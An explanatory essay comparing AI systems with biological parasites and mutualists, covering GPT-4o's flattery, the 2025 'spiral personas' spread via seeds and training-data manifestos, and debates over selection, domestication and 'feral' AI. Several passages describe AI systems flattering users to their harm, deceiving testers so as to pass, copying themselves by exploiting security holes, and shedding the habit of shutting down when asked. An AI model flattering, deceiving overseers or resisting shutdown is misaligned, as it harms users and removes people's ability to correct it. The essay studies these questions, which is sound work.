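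Flattery can't have been the only reason people campaigned to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found that some people resisted because they had built the model into their professional work, and others because they had become attached to it. A user whose work benefited from GPT-4o had something like a mutualism with it, while the same weights may have exploited another user, much as a protective microbe can help one host and burden another.

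### Copies, children and welfare

Biologists measure the benefit to each partner by its fitness, meaning how many descendants it leaves, and this gives strange results for people. An AI system would count as a parasite if it helped a couple use contraception reliably, because that lowers their fitness, and it might count as a mutualist if it talked them out of it. A reader of *Persona Parasitology*, a 2026 post by Douglas, suggested asking whether people have more grandchildren because of an AI friend, but hardly anyone would choose a chatbot that way, because people care about welfare. By fitness alone, the woman with the business plan has suffered no harm unless her losses also affect how many children she has. If they don't, biologists would call the relationship commensalism, in which one partner gains and the other is unaffected.

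Copies of an AI system are easy to count, but the count doesn't show that anything has benefited. The fonts on a popular phone are also copied in enormous numbers, and people don't think the fonts benefit from this.

One compromise would be to count a better life as the benefit for people and more copies as the benefit for the AI system. Whether both benefit in this sense is worth knowing, but the biology of mutualism doesn't explain it. The biological explanations would carry over only if making users' lives better led to more copies of whatever improved them, and in the flattery example, making a user's life worse led to more copies.

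Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could have welfare. Some hold that only a being with feelings can be better or worse off, and they disagree about whether an AI system could have feelings. Others think having aims that can succeed or fail is enough, so a system with stable goals might have welfare even if it felt nothing. Still others think only living things have welfare, so in their view an AI system cannot benefit from anything.

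The number of possible welfare subjects also depends on the unit chosen. Lopez estimated that users opened about 15.8 billion chats with GPT-4o between the start of April and 7 August 2025. If each chat had even a 0.01 per cent claim to personhood, together they would be morally equivalent to about 1.6 million people. If welfare belongs to the set of weights instead, there is only one possible subject. The same uncertainty about personhood also applies to all the chats at once, so the true number might be zero or billions, and 1.6 million is only a weighted average of the two.

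Asking the system about itself doesn't help much. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model, running a vending-machine business, that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Such claims probably come from the human characters in the training text, and reports of feelings could have the same origin. Lopez nonetheless takes reports of feelings seriously, arguing that a close enough simulation of an author might say things for the same sorts of reasons a person would. The personas in Lopez's study often wrote of an "ache" at having no continuity between chats, which is neither a human experience nor, as far as Lopez knew, a science fiction theme. Lopez could not yet tell whether they came up with the word independently or picked it up from one another.

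### The spiral personas of 2025

These personas are a hard case because what spread may not have been any of the five candidates. In April 2025, many GPT-4o users began reporting that their AI had "awakened". Lopez went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand, along with a few other websites, and found almost no such reports before January 2025, a few after that, and many more from the start of April. The personas wrote about consciousness, recursion and, above all, "The Spiral", a symbol with a quasi-religious meaning.

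A typical user first posted an introduction on the persona's behalf. The user's earlier interests then faded from the account, and the AI came to write most of the posts. Some users spread "seeds", short prompts meant to evoke such personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", collections of text that define one persona so it can reappear elsewhere. Others founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights or published manifestos, many explicitly intended to end up in future models' training data. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, Lopez reported that about 30 per cent of cases led to such a project. Users had also moved their personas to models from several other companies.

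Lopez called most of these relationships parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. Few cases involved psychosis, and many seemed benign. The outcomes included, in Lopez's words, "everything from preventing suicide to causing suicide".

The evidence shows that the pattern existed, but not how common or harmful it was. Lopez could find only people who posted publicly, so anyone who kept a persona private is missing. Lopez had no comparison group and judged harm from posts without examining anyone. Lopez's risk factors, such as heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism, are impressions from the same posts. To protect the users, Lopez also said little about their particular delusions, which makes the judgement of harm hard to check. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's later, uncertain estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, or one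 for every 19,000 of the daily users Lopez assumed ChatGPT had.

A commenter under Lopez's post compared it to an account of Christians that never mentions what Christians believe. People who think a sentient being needs their help have an ordinary reason to post its messages, and the commenter thought "misguided altruism" a better description than parasitism. Lopez replied that a host's willingness doesn't matter, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy and excited too. That is a fair answer about harm, but it doesn't help predict which texts will spread, because people's beliefs affect what they choose to pass on.

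### The pattern as the parasite

Lopez regarded the persona as the agent and the language model as the material it lived in. Douglas thinks the comparison with parasites is at least worth trying, because parasites have evolved many times wherever there were hosts with resources and ways to capture those resources and spread. People have time and attention, and chatbots can write persuasively. But Douglas disagrees with Lopez about what the parasite would be. Douglas thinks the replicator, the thing that gets copied and whose differences affect how often it is copied, would be a pattern of information that can live in both models and people. The persona would be only a symptom of that pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a virus.

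A persona could therefore sincerely want friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people, so its good intentions offer little reassurance. Douglas adds that a pattern might spread better if its personas appear to suffer, or even if they really do. Their pleas would then be poor evidence of whether they suffer, though the pleas might still be true.

Parasites that need a healthy host in order to spread tend to harm it less. Douglas applies this to four routes by which a pattern could travel:

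| Route | Nearest biological route | What the user must still be able to do | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Direct contact | Keep coming back | Low, perhaps mutualism |
| Posts that recruit other users | A carrier, as with mosquitoes and malaria | Post | Higher |
| Text that reaches training data | Contaminated surroundings | Upload it once | Potentially the highest |
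| Messages between AI systems | Direct contact between AI systems | Nothing | Unclear, with no selection against it |

A private relationship between a persona and one user is a poor match for its biological counterpart, a parasite that spreads by direct contact. Such a parasite becomes milder because its host has to stay well enough to infect someone else. A persona that stays with one user lasts a long time but doesn't spread to other users. Selection could favour milder personas only if lasting longer gave them more chances to be copied, for example when the user moves to a new model.

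Ideas may already be spreading between AI systems. New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. An agent there announced that it had founded a religion. One person can register many accounts and tell an agent what to post, so the number of accounts is weak evidence that anything is spreading without human involvement.

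Douglas made four predictions. Distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to its own transmission route. Features that help a pattern spread, such as demands for continuity and AI rights, would persist, while decoration such as spirals would drift. If companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would replace them. Very mild cases of harm would become more common and moderate ones less common, while severe cases would continue. Three parasitologists read the post and found its parasitology broadly sensible, but they were not assessing its claims about chatbots.

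Douglas also listed four disanalogies. Text can recombine freely, so a "strain" may not hold together as a biological lineage does. Language models can reason, so a pattern that includes instructions to try things and keep what works could adapt faster than any parasite. The models are unstable hosts because companies replace them every few months, which might favour patterns that can live in any model or might drive many patterns extinct. And people control the training, the models' behaviour and the websites, so they can change the environment in which the pattern evolves. This last disanalogy looks the most damaging to the analogy, judging by what happened to GPT-4o.

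### What has happened since

According to Douglas, it would be evidence against strong selection, and so against the parasite view, if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, with the same dynamics, style and kind of user. Single personas using several routes at once would also count against the parasite view.

Posts about spiral personas fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to a report in The Verge that TechRepublic summarised that August. About half of the accounts that Lopez had first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject, and newer models could still produce the behaviour under some conditions. The themes in TechRepublic's account are still consciousness, hidden knowledge, AI rights and The Spiral, with no sign of separate strains for separate routes. Lopez had already found projects in 2025 that combined seeds, spores, recruitment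 and manifestos, the mixing that Douglas said would be a bad sign.

The prediction of distinct strains has little support so far. It isn't quite refuted, because neither Lopez nor TechRepublic sorts the cases by route, and a few small specialised strains could have gone unnoticed. Douglas had also warned that if the phenomenon stayed small, there might be too few generations for strains to separate, but conceded that parasitology would then be of little use for prediction.

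A more basic question is whether the pattern was being copied at all. A replicator's new copies come from old ones. Some spiral personas did arise that way. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, and about half of them worked. But CivAI reports that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously. Lopez also induced something like it in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that can't have inherited the pattern from the personas' posts, because its training data ends in August 2024, before they became common.

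Douglas gives a partial answer in a footnote, comparing the pattern to a prion, a misfolded protein that can arise by itself and then make other proteins misfold. But if most cases arise by themselves, it is more useful to ask what makes models prone to them. TechRepublic points to research at Anthropic in which emotional disclosures and philosophical talk about a model's identity drew open-weight models away from their usual assistant persona, while coding and writing conversations did so far less. Many long conversations could therefore drift towards similar characters without the pattern spreading from one to another.

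A commenter under Douglas's post reached a similar conclusion because the loss of GPT-4o seemed to have stopped new cases from appearing on a large scale. The commenter blamed simple habits that training had put into that model's weights. This explanation fits the timing of the surge, which came just after a GPT-4o update on 27 March 2025 that Lopez considered the most likely cause. Users moved some personas to other models, and some accounts carried on afterwards, so saved text and devoted users could keep a persona going once it existed. But if the weights started most of the cases, the spiral personas were more like a product fault than an epidemic, and OpenAI could remove much of the fault by withdrawing the product.

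## Does it matter that AI is designed rather than evolved?

The word "designed" covers several features, and an AI system can have some of them without the others. OpenAI built GPT-4o, but there is no sign that any engineer set out to give it the spiral personas, in which it talked about spirals. The distinction matters here because people who doubt that biology has much to teach about AI often start from the fact that organisms evolved and AI systems are designed.

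### What "designed" can mean

Engineers can direct variation by changing a model to fix a known weakness, whereas mutations in bacteria arise whether or not they would be useful. People can also direct selection by deciding what counts as good and keeping whatever scores well. Breeders did this with wheat and dogs for thousands of years without controlling which mutations arose. Improvements that an AI acquires during use can pass to later copies. When a bacterium adjusts to life in a root, the adjustment doesn't usually change its genes, but anyone can copy one AI agent's accumulated notes and tools to a thousand others. A designer may also foresee what a change will do, whereas natural selection involves no foresight.

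Foresight is the weakest of these features in AI. Training rewards certain answers and adjusts the weights until the model gives more of them. Many different sets of weights could earn the same reward but behave differently in situations that training didn't cover, so developers can't fully predict a model's behavior from what they rewarded. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to prevent this. He adds that researchers who used to talk about "designing" AI now talk about "steering" it.

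Some AI agents now do part of their own designing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, describe a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it works.

The mechanisms that keep biological partners helpful work in much the same way wherever a variant comes from. Westhoek and colleagues made a cheating bacterium in the laboratory by disabling a gene, and the nodules it lived in still stayed small. Who or what decides which variants get copied matters much more, and most of the argument about evolution and AI is about this selection.

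### Hendrycks's argument that selection will make AI selfish

Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems even though people build them. His argument has five premises:

1. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.
2. AI systems meet these conditions.
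3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish individuals, meaning those that spread their own information, often at the expense of others.
4. The mechanisms that make some organisms cooperate anyway, such as kinship and the return of favours, will not make AI systems cooperate with people once AI is far more capable than they are.
5. Competition between companies and between countries leaves developers little freedom to select against selfishness.

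He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection, which are very easy to meet. Hendrycks lists ten things that meet them, including languages, musical genres and car designs. Inheritance requires only some similarity between successive versions, so even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its makers reuse an earlier model's data or architecture. But car designs have evolved in this sense for more than a century without this making cars a threat to their drivers, so meeting the conditions isn't enough to make something dangerous. Hendrycks's explanation is that cars are not agents, while AI systems can be. He therefore also has to show that selection among agents favours bad ones.

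"Selfish" in this argument describes what gets copied, not motives. Hendrycks counts an AI system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless as selfish, even if it has no idea what a human is. By the same definition, a system that spreads because it looks after its users well is selfish too, just as a mother who feeds her child is spreading her genes. AI systems that are selfish in this sense could still be motivated to cooperate with people, unless neglecting or deceiving people is the better way to get copied.

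Hendrycks gives some reasons to expect that competition will favor AI systems with harmful traits. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is, and a system that a firm relies on for its daily operations is harder to switch off. These reasons are plausible, but each depends on circumstances. For example, the agent that only avoids getting caught does better where enforcement is weak or fines are smaller than the profits.

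Hendrycks supports the general claim with an equation that George Price devised for any evolving population. It splits the change in the average of a trait, z̄, over one generation into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average number. The first part is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second part is the average difference between the copies and their originals.

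Suppose two chatbots are equally common. One misleads its users in 10 of every 1,000 conversations and the other in 30, so the average is 20. If the more misleading one gets three times as many copies as the other, the average among the copies rises to 25, and the selection part is +5. If the company then retrains every copy so that it misleads users in 8 fewer conversations per 1,000, the second part is −8 and the average falls to 17. The chatbots end up more honest on average, even though selection favoured the more misleading one.

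In wild organisms the second part is often small, because random mutations rarely push a whole population far in one direction in a single generation. In AI it could easily be the larger part. In an appendix, Hendrycks states the conditions for selection more exactly, and one of them is that traits pass to the next generation without a systematic bias. Retraining introduces such a bias. The bias may be too weak to offset selection, or may push the wrong way, but the conditions no longer determine which way the average will move.

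His answer is that developers are not free to shape AI as they like. A company that spends money on making its chatbots less misleading may lose customers to one that does not, so competition determines what looks like a human choice. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". The argument therefore depends mainly on its premise about competition, which concerns markets and governments more than biology.

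### Is AI development closer to domestication?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this tells us much about what will evolve. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space" in which evolving populations can be placed. Its dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations at one end are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, while others are marginal, such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not mutate.

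AI systems differ somewhat from the clear cases of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so their systems don't have separate lines of descent. New versions can differ greatly from old ones. Above all, intelligent agents direct the process. Boudry and Friederich think directed selection matters more than directed variation, because even random changes lead to different results when someone chooses among them. In the chatbot example, a company that made more copies of the honest chatbot would make the selection part of the equation negative before any retraining.

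Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems with domestication. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, which makes house cats a doubtful case because most choose their own mates. People often kill dogs that attack humans or keep them from breeding, and as a result many breeds are meek and obedient. This counts as natural selection under Lewontin's broad definition, yet it has produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using that definition to show that AI systems are subject to natural selection, then predicting the results of a narrower kind in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

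Dogs' genes have spread by producing an animal that people like. Boudry and Friederich think a breeder's taste already explains a spaniel's floppy ears, so it adds nothing to say that the spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving it those ears.

Boudry and Friederich readily admit that domesticated does not mean safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The outcome depends on what the breeders want and what they can get. This brings the dispute back to competition, where Boudry and Friederich cite aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They make a similar argument about nuclear power.

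Aviation shows that competition need not make a product less safe. But competition favours what buyers and regulators can see, and many of the effects AI systems have on people are harder to see than a plane crash, which is public and where everyone knows the airline. The woman whose chatbot praised her bad business plan liked the product for most of a year, and when her savings ran out she might well have blamed the economy.

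Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power over many generations, selfish and domineering systems would probably evolve. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral".

### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

In April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on what they call evolvable AI. They describe two scenarios in their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

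One example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of those parasites. People had designed Tierra and its rules, so a designed origin gives little protection against parasitism once nobody is choosing which programs get copied.

The distinction is close to the one between domesticated and feral AI, but the three scientists find breeding much less reassuring. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers bred animals and plants for traits, such as higher milk yield, that don't make their reproduction harder to control. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving people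 and escaping their control.

The claim about livestock is not quite right. According to the same release, thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals more controllable, which would be surprising if breeders had selected only for traits unrelated to control. They selected for tameness as well as milk, which supports Boudry and Friederich. But the contrast with AI still holds in a weaker form, because no farmer ever tried to breed an animal that was both tame and more intelligent than humans.

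In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on his own site, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that a wish to dominate has to come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He says people have selected chess computers for cognitive ability for decades, and that these now far outplay every grandmaster without having become any harder to control. Quillette ran a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

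Chess programs are a weak example because skill at chess doesn't help a program get around the computer's owner. Skill at writing software and persuading people helps a great deal, and developers now select for both. Boudry is right that greater ability doesn't by itself give a system a motive to escape. But selecting for intelligence removes a safety margin, because a system with the wrong aims could stay in use harmlessly only if it was too stupid to cause trouble.

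The two sides also disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. One ability it improves is modifying code, including its own. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, a set of software bugs to fix and a set of programming exercises, so people still decide what succeeds. This seems correct. The Darwin Gödel Machine automates variation but not the choice of criteria, so it is an unusually fast kind of breeding.

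Boudry also denies that many independent users amount to an ecosystem. Thousands of medieval farmers, each with their own preferences, bred crops without a central plan, and their crops did not go wild. If some users select chatbots for addictiveness, he says, then people are breeding harmful products, as tobacco companies did. That description is fair, but such products still harm the people who use them. Whether AI will be a good partner depends less on whether selection is blind than on whether the people doing the selecting want what is good for its users.

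In a second exchange, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. It adds that there is a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants this risk but replies that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. His earlier paper with Friederich had mentioned that this kind of breeding sometimes produced poisonous varieties of potato.

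Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models deceive their users, and that testing exposes half of the deceivers. The developer discards those 10, and 10 of the remaining 90 still deceive, so testing has cut the share from 20 to about 11 per cent. But the remaining deceivers are all of the kind that passes the tests, and if the next version builds on the surviving models, the same tests will be less effective against it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this effect to antibiotic resistance. Boudry accepts it for AI systems that have gone feral, but the calculation assumes only that tests are imperfect and that later models inherit some traits from those that pass.

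A dog also cannot work out what its breeder is looking for and behave that way only while the breeder is watching. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that does this. They reply that it would have to be selfish already, so the objection assumes what selection was supposed to explain. They are right that evolution would not have produced the selfishness, but the danger remains, because training can give a system aims that nobody intended, and hiding those aims would then help the system be selected.

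Boudry doubts that current language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. Moths evolved false eyes on their wings because moths that fooled birds left more descendants. He says a deployed model gains no such benefit and only imitates deceptive people in its training text. But if companies run more copies of models that please their users, a model's behaviour does affect how many copies of it run. Boudry also argues that deception currently reduces that number because companies retrain models that deceive, which is probably true when they notice the deception.

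As evidence that the danger is near, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they did so by exploiting security holes in the machines that hosted them. They say this copying did not come from evolution. Still, it means that systems people designed for other purposes can meet one condition for an ecosystem, copying without a human decision.

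### Partnerships that people have engineered

Biologists have built several mutualisms in the laboratory. These mutualisms are a useful test of whether design matters, because people designed them and evolution then continued to act on them.

Wenying Shou's laboratory engineered two strains of baker's yeast that feed each other. One strain cannot make lysine, which it needs to build proteins, and produces too much hypoxanthine, which cells can use to make part of their DNA. The other strain needs hypoxanthine and produces too much lysine. The researchers caused this overproduction by disabling the feedback that normally limits how much of each product a cell makes. Making the surplus takes resources that a strain could otherwise use to grow. Because the two strains do not mate, they can stand in for two species.

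In *Disentangling strictly self-serving mutations from win-win mutations in a mutualistic microbial community*, Hart, Pineda and colleagues (2019) grew nine of these communities for about 100 generations in well-mixed liquid that contained neither nutrient. Both strains survived throughout, and neither could have survived alone. The strain that needs lysine got much better at living on very little of it. More than 20 evolved clones could all form small colonies at a lysine concentration where their ancestor could not.

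Of five clones that the team examined closely, three also released more hypoxanthine per cell than the ancestor, and all three carried an extra copy of chromosome 14. Yet the partner strain grew no faster with the mutant than with the ancestor. One gene on the chromosome helps the cell take up lysine. Another delays cell division and so makes cells bigger, and the bigger cells released more hypoxanthine. But bigger cells also use more lysine, so a given amount of lysine produced fewer of them, and the hypoxanthine released per unit of lysine was the same as before.

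The extra chromosome also appeared in all five cultures in which the lysine-needing strain evolved alone with little lysine. So selection was favouring better lysine uptake, and the cells also became bigger because the genes for uptake and cell size are on the same chromosome. A breeder who measured hypoxanthine per cell would have recorded an improvement in the strain's service to its partner, even though the partner received no more help than before.

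The engineered yeast's protection against cheaters came from its environment, not from its altered genes. In *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating*, researchers added a third strain that consumed lysine and released nothing for its partner, which let it grow about 2 per cent faster than the cooperator. When the cells grew in fixed positions and kept the same neighbours, partner fidelity feedback favoured the cooperators. When the cells were mixed, the results varied from one culture to the next.

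A hundred generations is also a short test against such a cheater. If it grows 2 per cent faster, it completes 102 doublings while the cooperator completes 100, so its ratio to the cooperator rises only fourfold. A cheater that began as one cell in a million would then be four in a million, too few to notice. The nine communities show that two strains that need each other can stay together while both adapt, but they are weak evidence that help which slows the helper's growth would last for thousands of generations.

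Engineered partners can also improve their joint performance considerably. In *Adaptive Evolution of Synthetic Cooperating Communities Improves Growth Performance*, Zhang and Reed (2014) made two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* depend on each other by pairing one that could not make leucine with one that could not make lysine. As the strains evolved together, selection made the pair grow about three times as fast as before.

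*Single mutation makes Escherichia coli an insect mutualist* (Koga et al., 2022) describes an experiment that started without any designed exchange. The stinkbug *Plautia stali* normally depends on a gut bacterium and mostly dies without it. The researchers gave newly hatched stinkbugs *E. coli* instead, and only a few survived to adulthood. The strain mutated unusually fast, and in each generation the researchers took bacteria from the insects that had matured soonest or had the healthiest colour and gave them to the next. Several bacterial lines independently evolved so that many more of the insects reached adulthood.

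The helpful lines had mutations that broke the system *E. coli* uses to prefer some sugars over other foods. When the researchers deliberately made one of these mutations in ordinary *E. coli*, that change alone turned it into a mutualist. So it made no difference to the stinkbug whether the mutation arose by accident or by design. But probably no one would have thought to try that gene first, and it took selection to find it. The researchers selected the bacteria as a breeder would, and this worked because they chose them by how well their hosts did. The improved bacteria grew more slowly than their ancestors, so selection for fast growth in a flask would probably have eliminated them.

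In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, a third group (Giger and colleagues, 2024) forced two organisms together by injecting bacteria into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* with a very fine hollow needle. When they injected *E. coli*, the fungus walled off the affected part, which ended the partnership. A different bacterium, *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which lives naturally inside other strains of the same fungus, got into spores and so into the next generation, but only rarely, and at first carrying it badly reduced the fungus's success.

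The researchers then repeatedly selected and grew only the spores that contained bacteria. Over the following generations, the fungus accumulated mutations and most of the initial handicap disappeared. The bacterium also made its characteristic toxin in the new host, so a useful function had moved with it. Without this selection, fungi that carried no bacteria would have had the advantage, and the new partnership would probably have died out. The researchers brought the partners together by design, but the two became compatible only through generations of imposed selection.

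### Which predictions need blind selection?

Some predict that AI systems will come to strive for survival and resources, whatever their developers want, and will grow steadily harder to eradicate. Both predictions depend on blind selection or something very like it. For that, systems must copy themselves without a human decision, in an environment where nobody sets the selection criteria, for long enough that small advantages add up. Rana and Singh propose checking AI deployments for five ingredients: copying without human approval, prompts or memories that persist in the copies, some means of variation, a selection pressure, and access to outside tools or computers. An agent that can rent its own servers may have all five, but a chatbot that runs only where its company starts it does not copy itself without human approval.

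Even then the outcome is uncertain. Boudry expects a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. But his paper with Friederich treats most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because they don't mutate, so success in containing them is limited evidence that we could contain things that do.

Other predictions require only selection, whether blind or deliberate. Traits that lead to more copies become more common unless something counteracts them, whether or not anyone wanted them. Flattery could help keep GPT-4o available even if OpenAI didn't want the model to flatter people. Traits linked to a selected trait also spread, as large cells did in the yeast and as a tendency to express a wish to harm people did when researchers trained a model to write insecure code. Help that puts the helper at a disadvantage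 declines unless the helper gets something in return. Human choice ensures that return only if people choose partners by the help they give, as Koga's team did by selecting bacteria based on the health of the insects.

Some dangers don't require selection. Engineers can make large changes at once, so a harmful trait could appear in a single version of a model without building up over generations. Evolutionary theory neither predicts this nor rules it out.

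A reader of Boudry's essay remarked that feral dogs remain much friendlier than wolves because their ancestors lived under human selection and they still carry those genes. AI systems that escaped human control would likewise begin with whatever helpfulness their developers had given them. How long they kept it would depend on how much it hindered their survival. Politeness might last a long time because it would hardly hinder them, but a habit of shutting down when asked would be among the first to disappear, since every system that kept it could be stopped with a request.

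## Does it matter that people and AI share no reproductive fate?

People and AI systems don't reproduce together, and a company can make more copies of a model even if its users have no children. This doesn't by itself rule out calling an AI system a mutualist, because most mutualists don't reproduce together either. Bees and clover have no common offspring, and neither do pea plants and the bacteria in their roots. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, point out that even the two microbes that merged into the complex cell were unrelated, so common descent gave them no reason to cooperate.

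Partners in a biological mutualism stay useful to each other when the success of one raises the success of the other. They share a reproductive fate to the extent that whatever changes how many descendants one leaves also changes how many the other leaves. That extent varies widely among biological partnerships.

### From mitochondria to root bacteria

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, share nearly all of their reproductive fate with the organism they live in. They descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live outside a cell, and in humans they pass from mother to child in the egg. If a woman has no children, her mitochondria leave no descendants after her death. Zachar and Boza note that one could still describe the cell as exploiting its mitochondria for energy. A shared fate means that two lineages last or end together, but we can infer little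 from that about how they divide the work or who controls it.

Aphids and *Buchnera*, the bacteria that supply them with essential amino acids, also depend closely on each other. Leeks, dos Santos and West (2019) note in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* that the aphids cannot survive or reproduce without the bacteria. The bacteria pass from mother to young, but partners can still have different interests when inheritance is through mothers. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that kills male embryos in some insects, doesn't spread through males. It can gain by killing them if their sisters then have more to eat, while the mother loses half her young.

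Few symbionts spread only from a host to its offspring. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of parasites, almost all parasites that spread this way can also infect unrelated hosts. Those that can't are in danger of dying out.

Reproduction is less closely linked between legumes and their root bacteria, since each new plant picks up its bacteria from the soil. Yet the bacteria still depend heavily on plants. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* cites an estimate that more than 99 per cent of the rhizobia in a soybean field are inside nodules. When the nodules break down, they can increase the number in the soil up to 200-fold. In one study, a strain occupied only 7 per cent of the nodules, but where those nodules broke down in the soil, it became ten times as common as where the soybeans had been removed first. Five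 years later, it was still five times as common.

This dependence seems to align the partners fairly well. *Phenotypic and genomic signatures of interspecies cooperation and conflict* reports that the strains that did best also tended to help their plants most, even when several strains shared a plant. The study found little evidence of strains or genes that gained at the plant's expense. *Scent of a Symbiont* describes a meta-analysis with the same result. Some conflict remains over the number of nodules, because a plant with enough nitrogen stops making them, while every extra nodule benefits the bacteria.

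Even looser associations can show this pattern. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, picks up most of its microbes from the water around it. In *Community interactions among microbes give rise to host-microbiome mutualisms*, plants and microbes from two sites tended to do well together, and no single strain did significantly better than average while making its plant do worse. This surprised the researchers, who had not selected helpful strains and expected to pick up a few pathogens by chance.

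### What happens when researchers change the link

Comparisons between species can't show that a shared fate causes helpfulness, since the species differ in many other ways. In a few experiments, researchers have changed how a symbiont spreads and then observed how it evolved.

*Selection of benevolence in a host-parasite system* (Bull, Molineux and Rice, 1991) describes an early experiment on shared reproductive fate. It used a virus that infects *E. coli* without killing it. When an infected cell divides, its daughters inherit the virus, and virus particles can also leave the cell and infect others. When the researchers blocked the second route, a virus could multiply only as fast as the bacterium that carried it, and the variants that burdened their hosts least became common. When the virus could also infect new cells, a variant that slowed its host's growth could make up for this by spreading,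 and selection no longer favoured the less harmful variants.

Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, ran a similar experiment on a partnership that is normally helpful. Many jellyfish house algae that they pick up from seawater. In one treatment, the algae could pass only from parent to offspring, so their success depended on the jellyfish reproducing. In the other, they spread by infection, whether or not their host reproduced. The algae in the second treatment became parasites, multiplying faster inside the jellyfish and dispersing at a higher rate, while their hosts grew less and produced fewer young.

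Algae in the sea mostly spread by infection, so the result raises the question of why they have not all become parasites. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between the harm algae did to their hosts and the algae's own fitness, which may limit how harmful they become. *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite–mutualist continuum* (Drew, Stevens and King, 2021) reports that shifts from mutualism to parasitism seem to be rare in nature, and that symbionts more often go back to living without hosts. One likely reason for the difference between experiment and nature is that an experiment can supply new hosts however badly the old ones are doing.

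Even a steady supply of new hosts doesn't always end a mutualism. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, worked with a virus much like the one in the 1991 experiment. To their surprise, it made bacteria grow faster in their laboratory plates from the start. They put bacteria and virus through 20 rounds of growth, starting each round with uninfected bacteria as none, about 1 per cent or about half of the culture. By the end, the fastest-growing infected bacteria came from cultures where the virus could spread both to daughter cells and to uninfected bacteria. But virus from those cultures no longer helped the original strain of bacteria. The bacteria in those cultures had probably adapted to a virus that was becoming worse for bacteria newly exposed to it.

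### When inheritance gets in the way

Inheritance can even slow the evolution of help, according to a mathematical model by Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*. The model covers cases where symbionts that help more also infect more new hosts, for instance because hosts prefer them. In its general form, the strength of selection for helping is

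p(1 − S − I) + Sβ′

Here S and I are the numbers of uninfected and infected hosts, as fractions of the number the environment can support, p is the chance that a host's offspring inherit the symbiont, and β′ is how much infectiousness rises with each extra unit of help. The first part is the return through the host's offspring, which are more numerous if the symbiont helps, and the second is the return from infecting new hosts.

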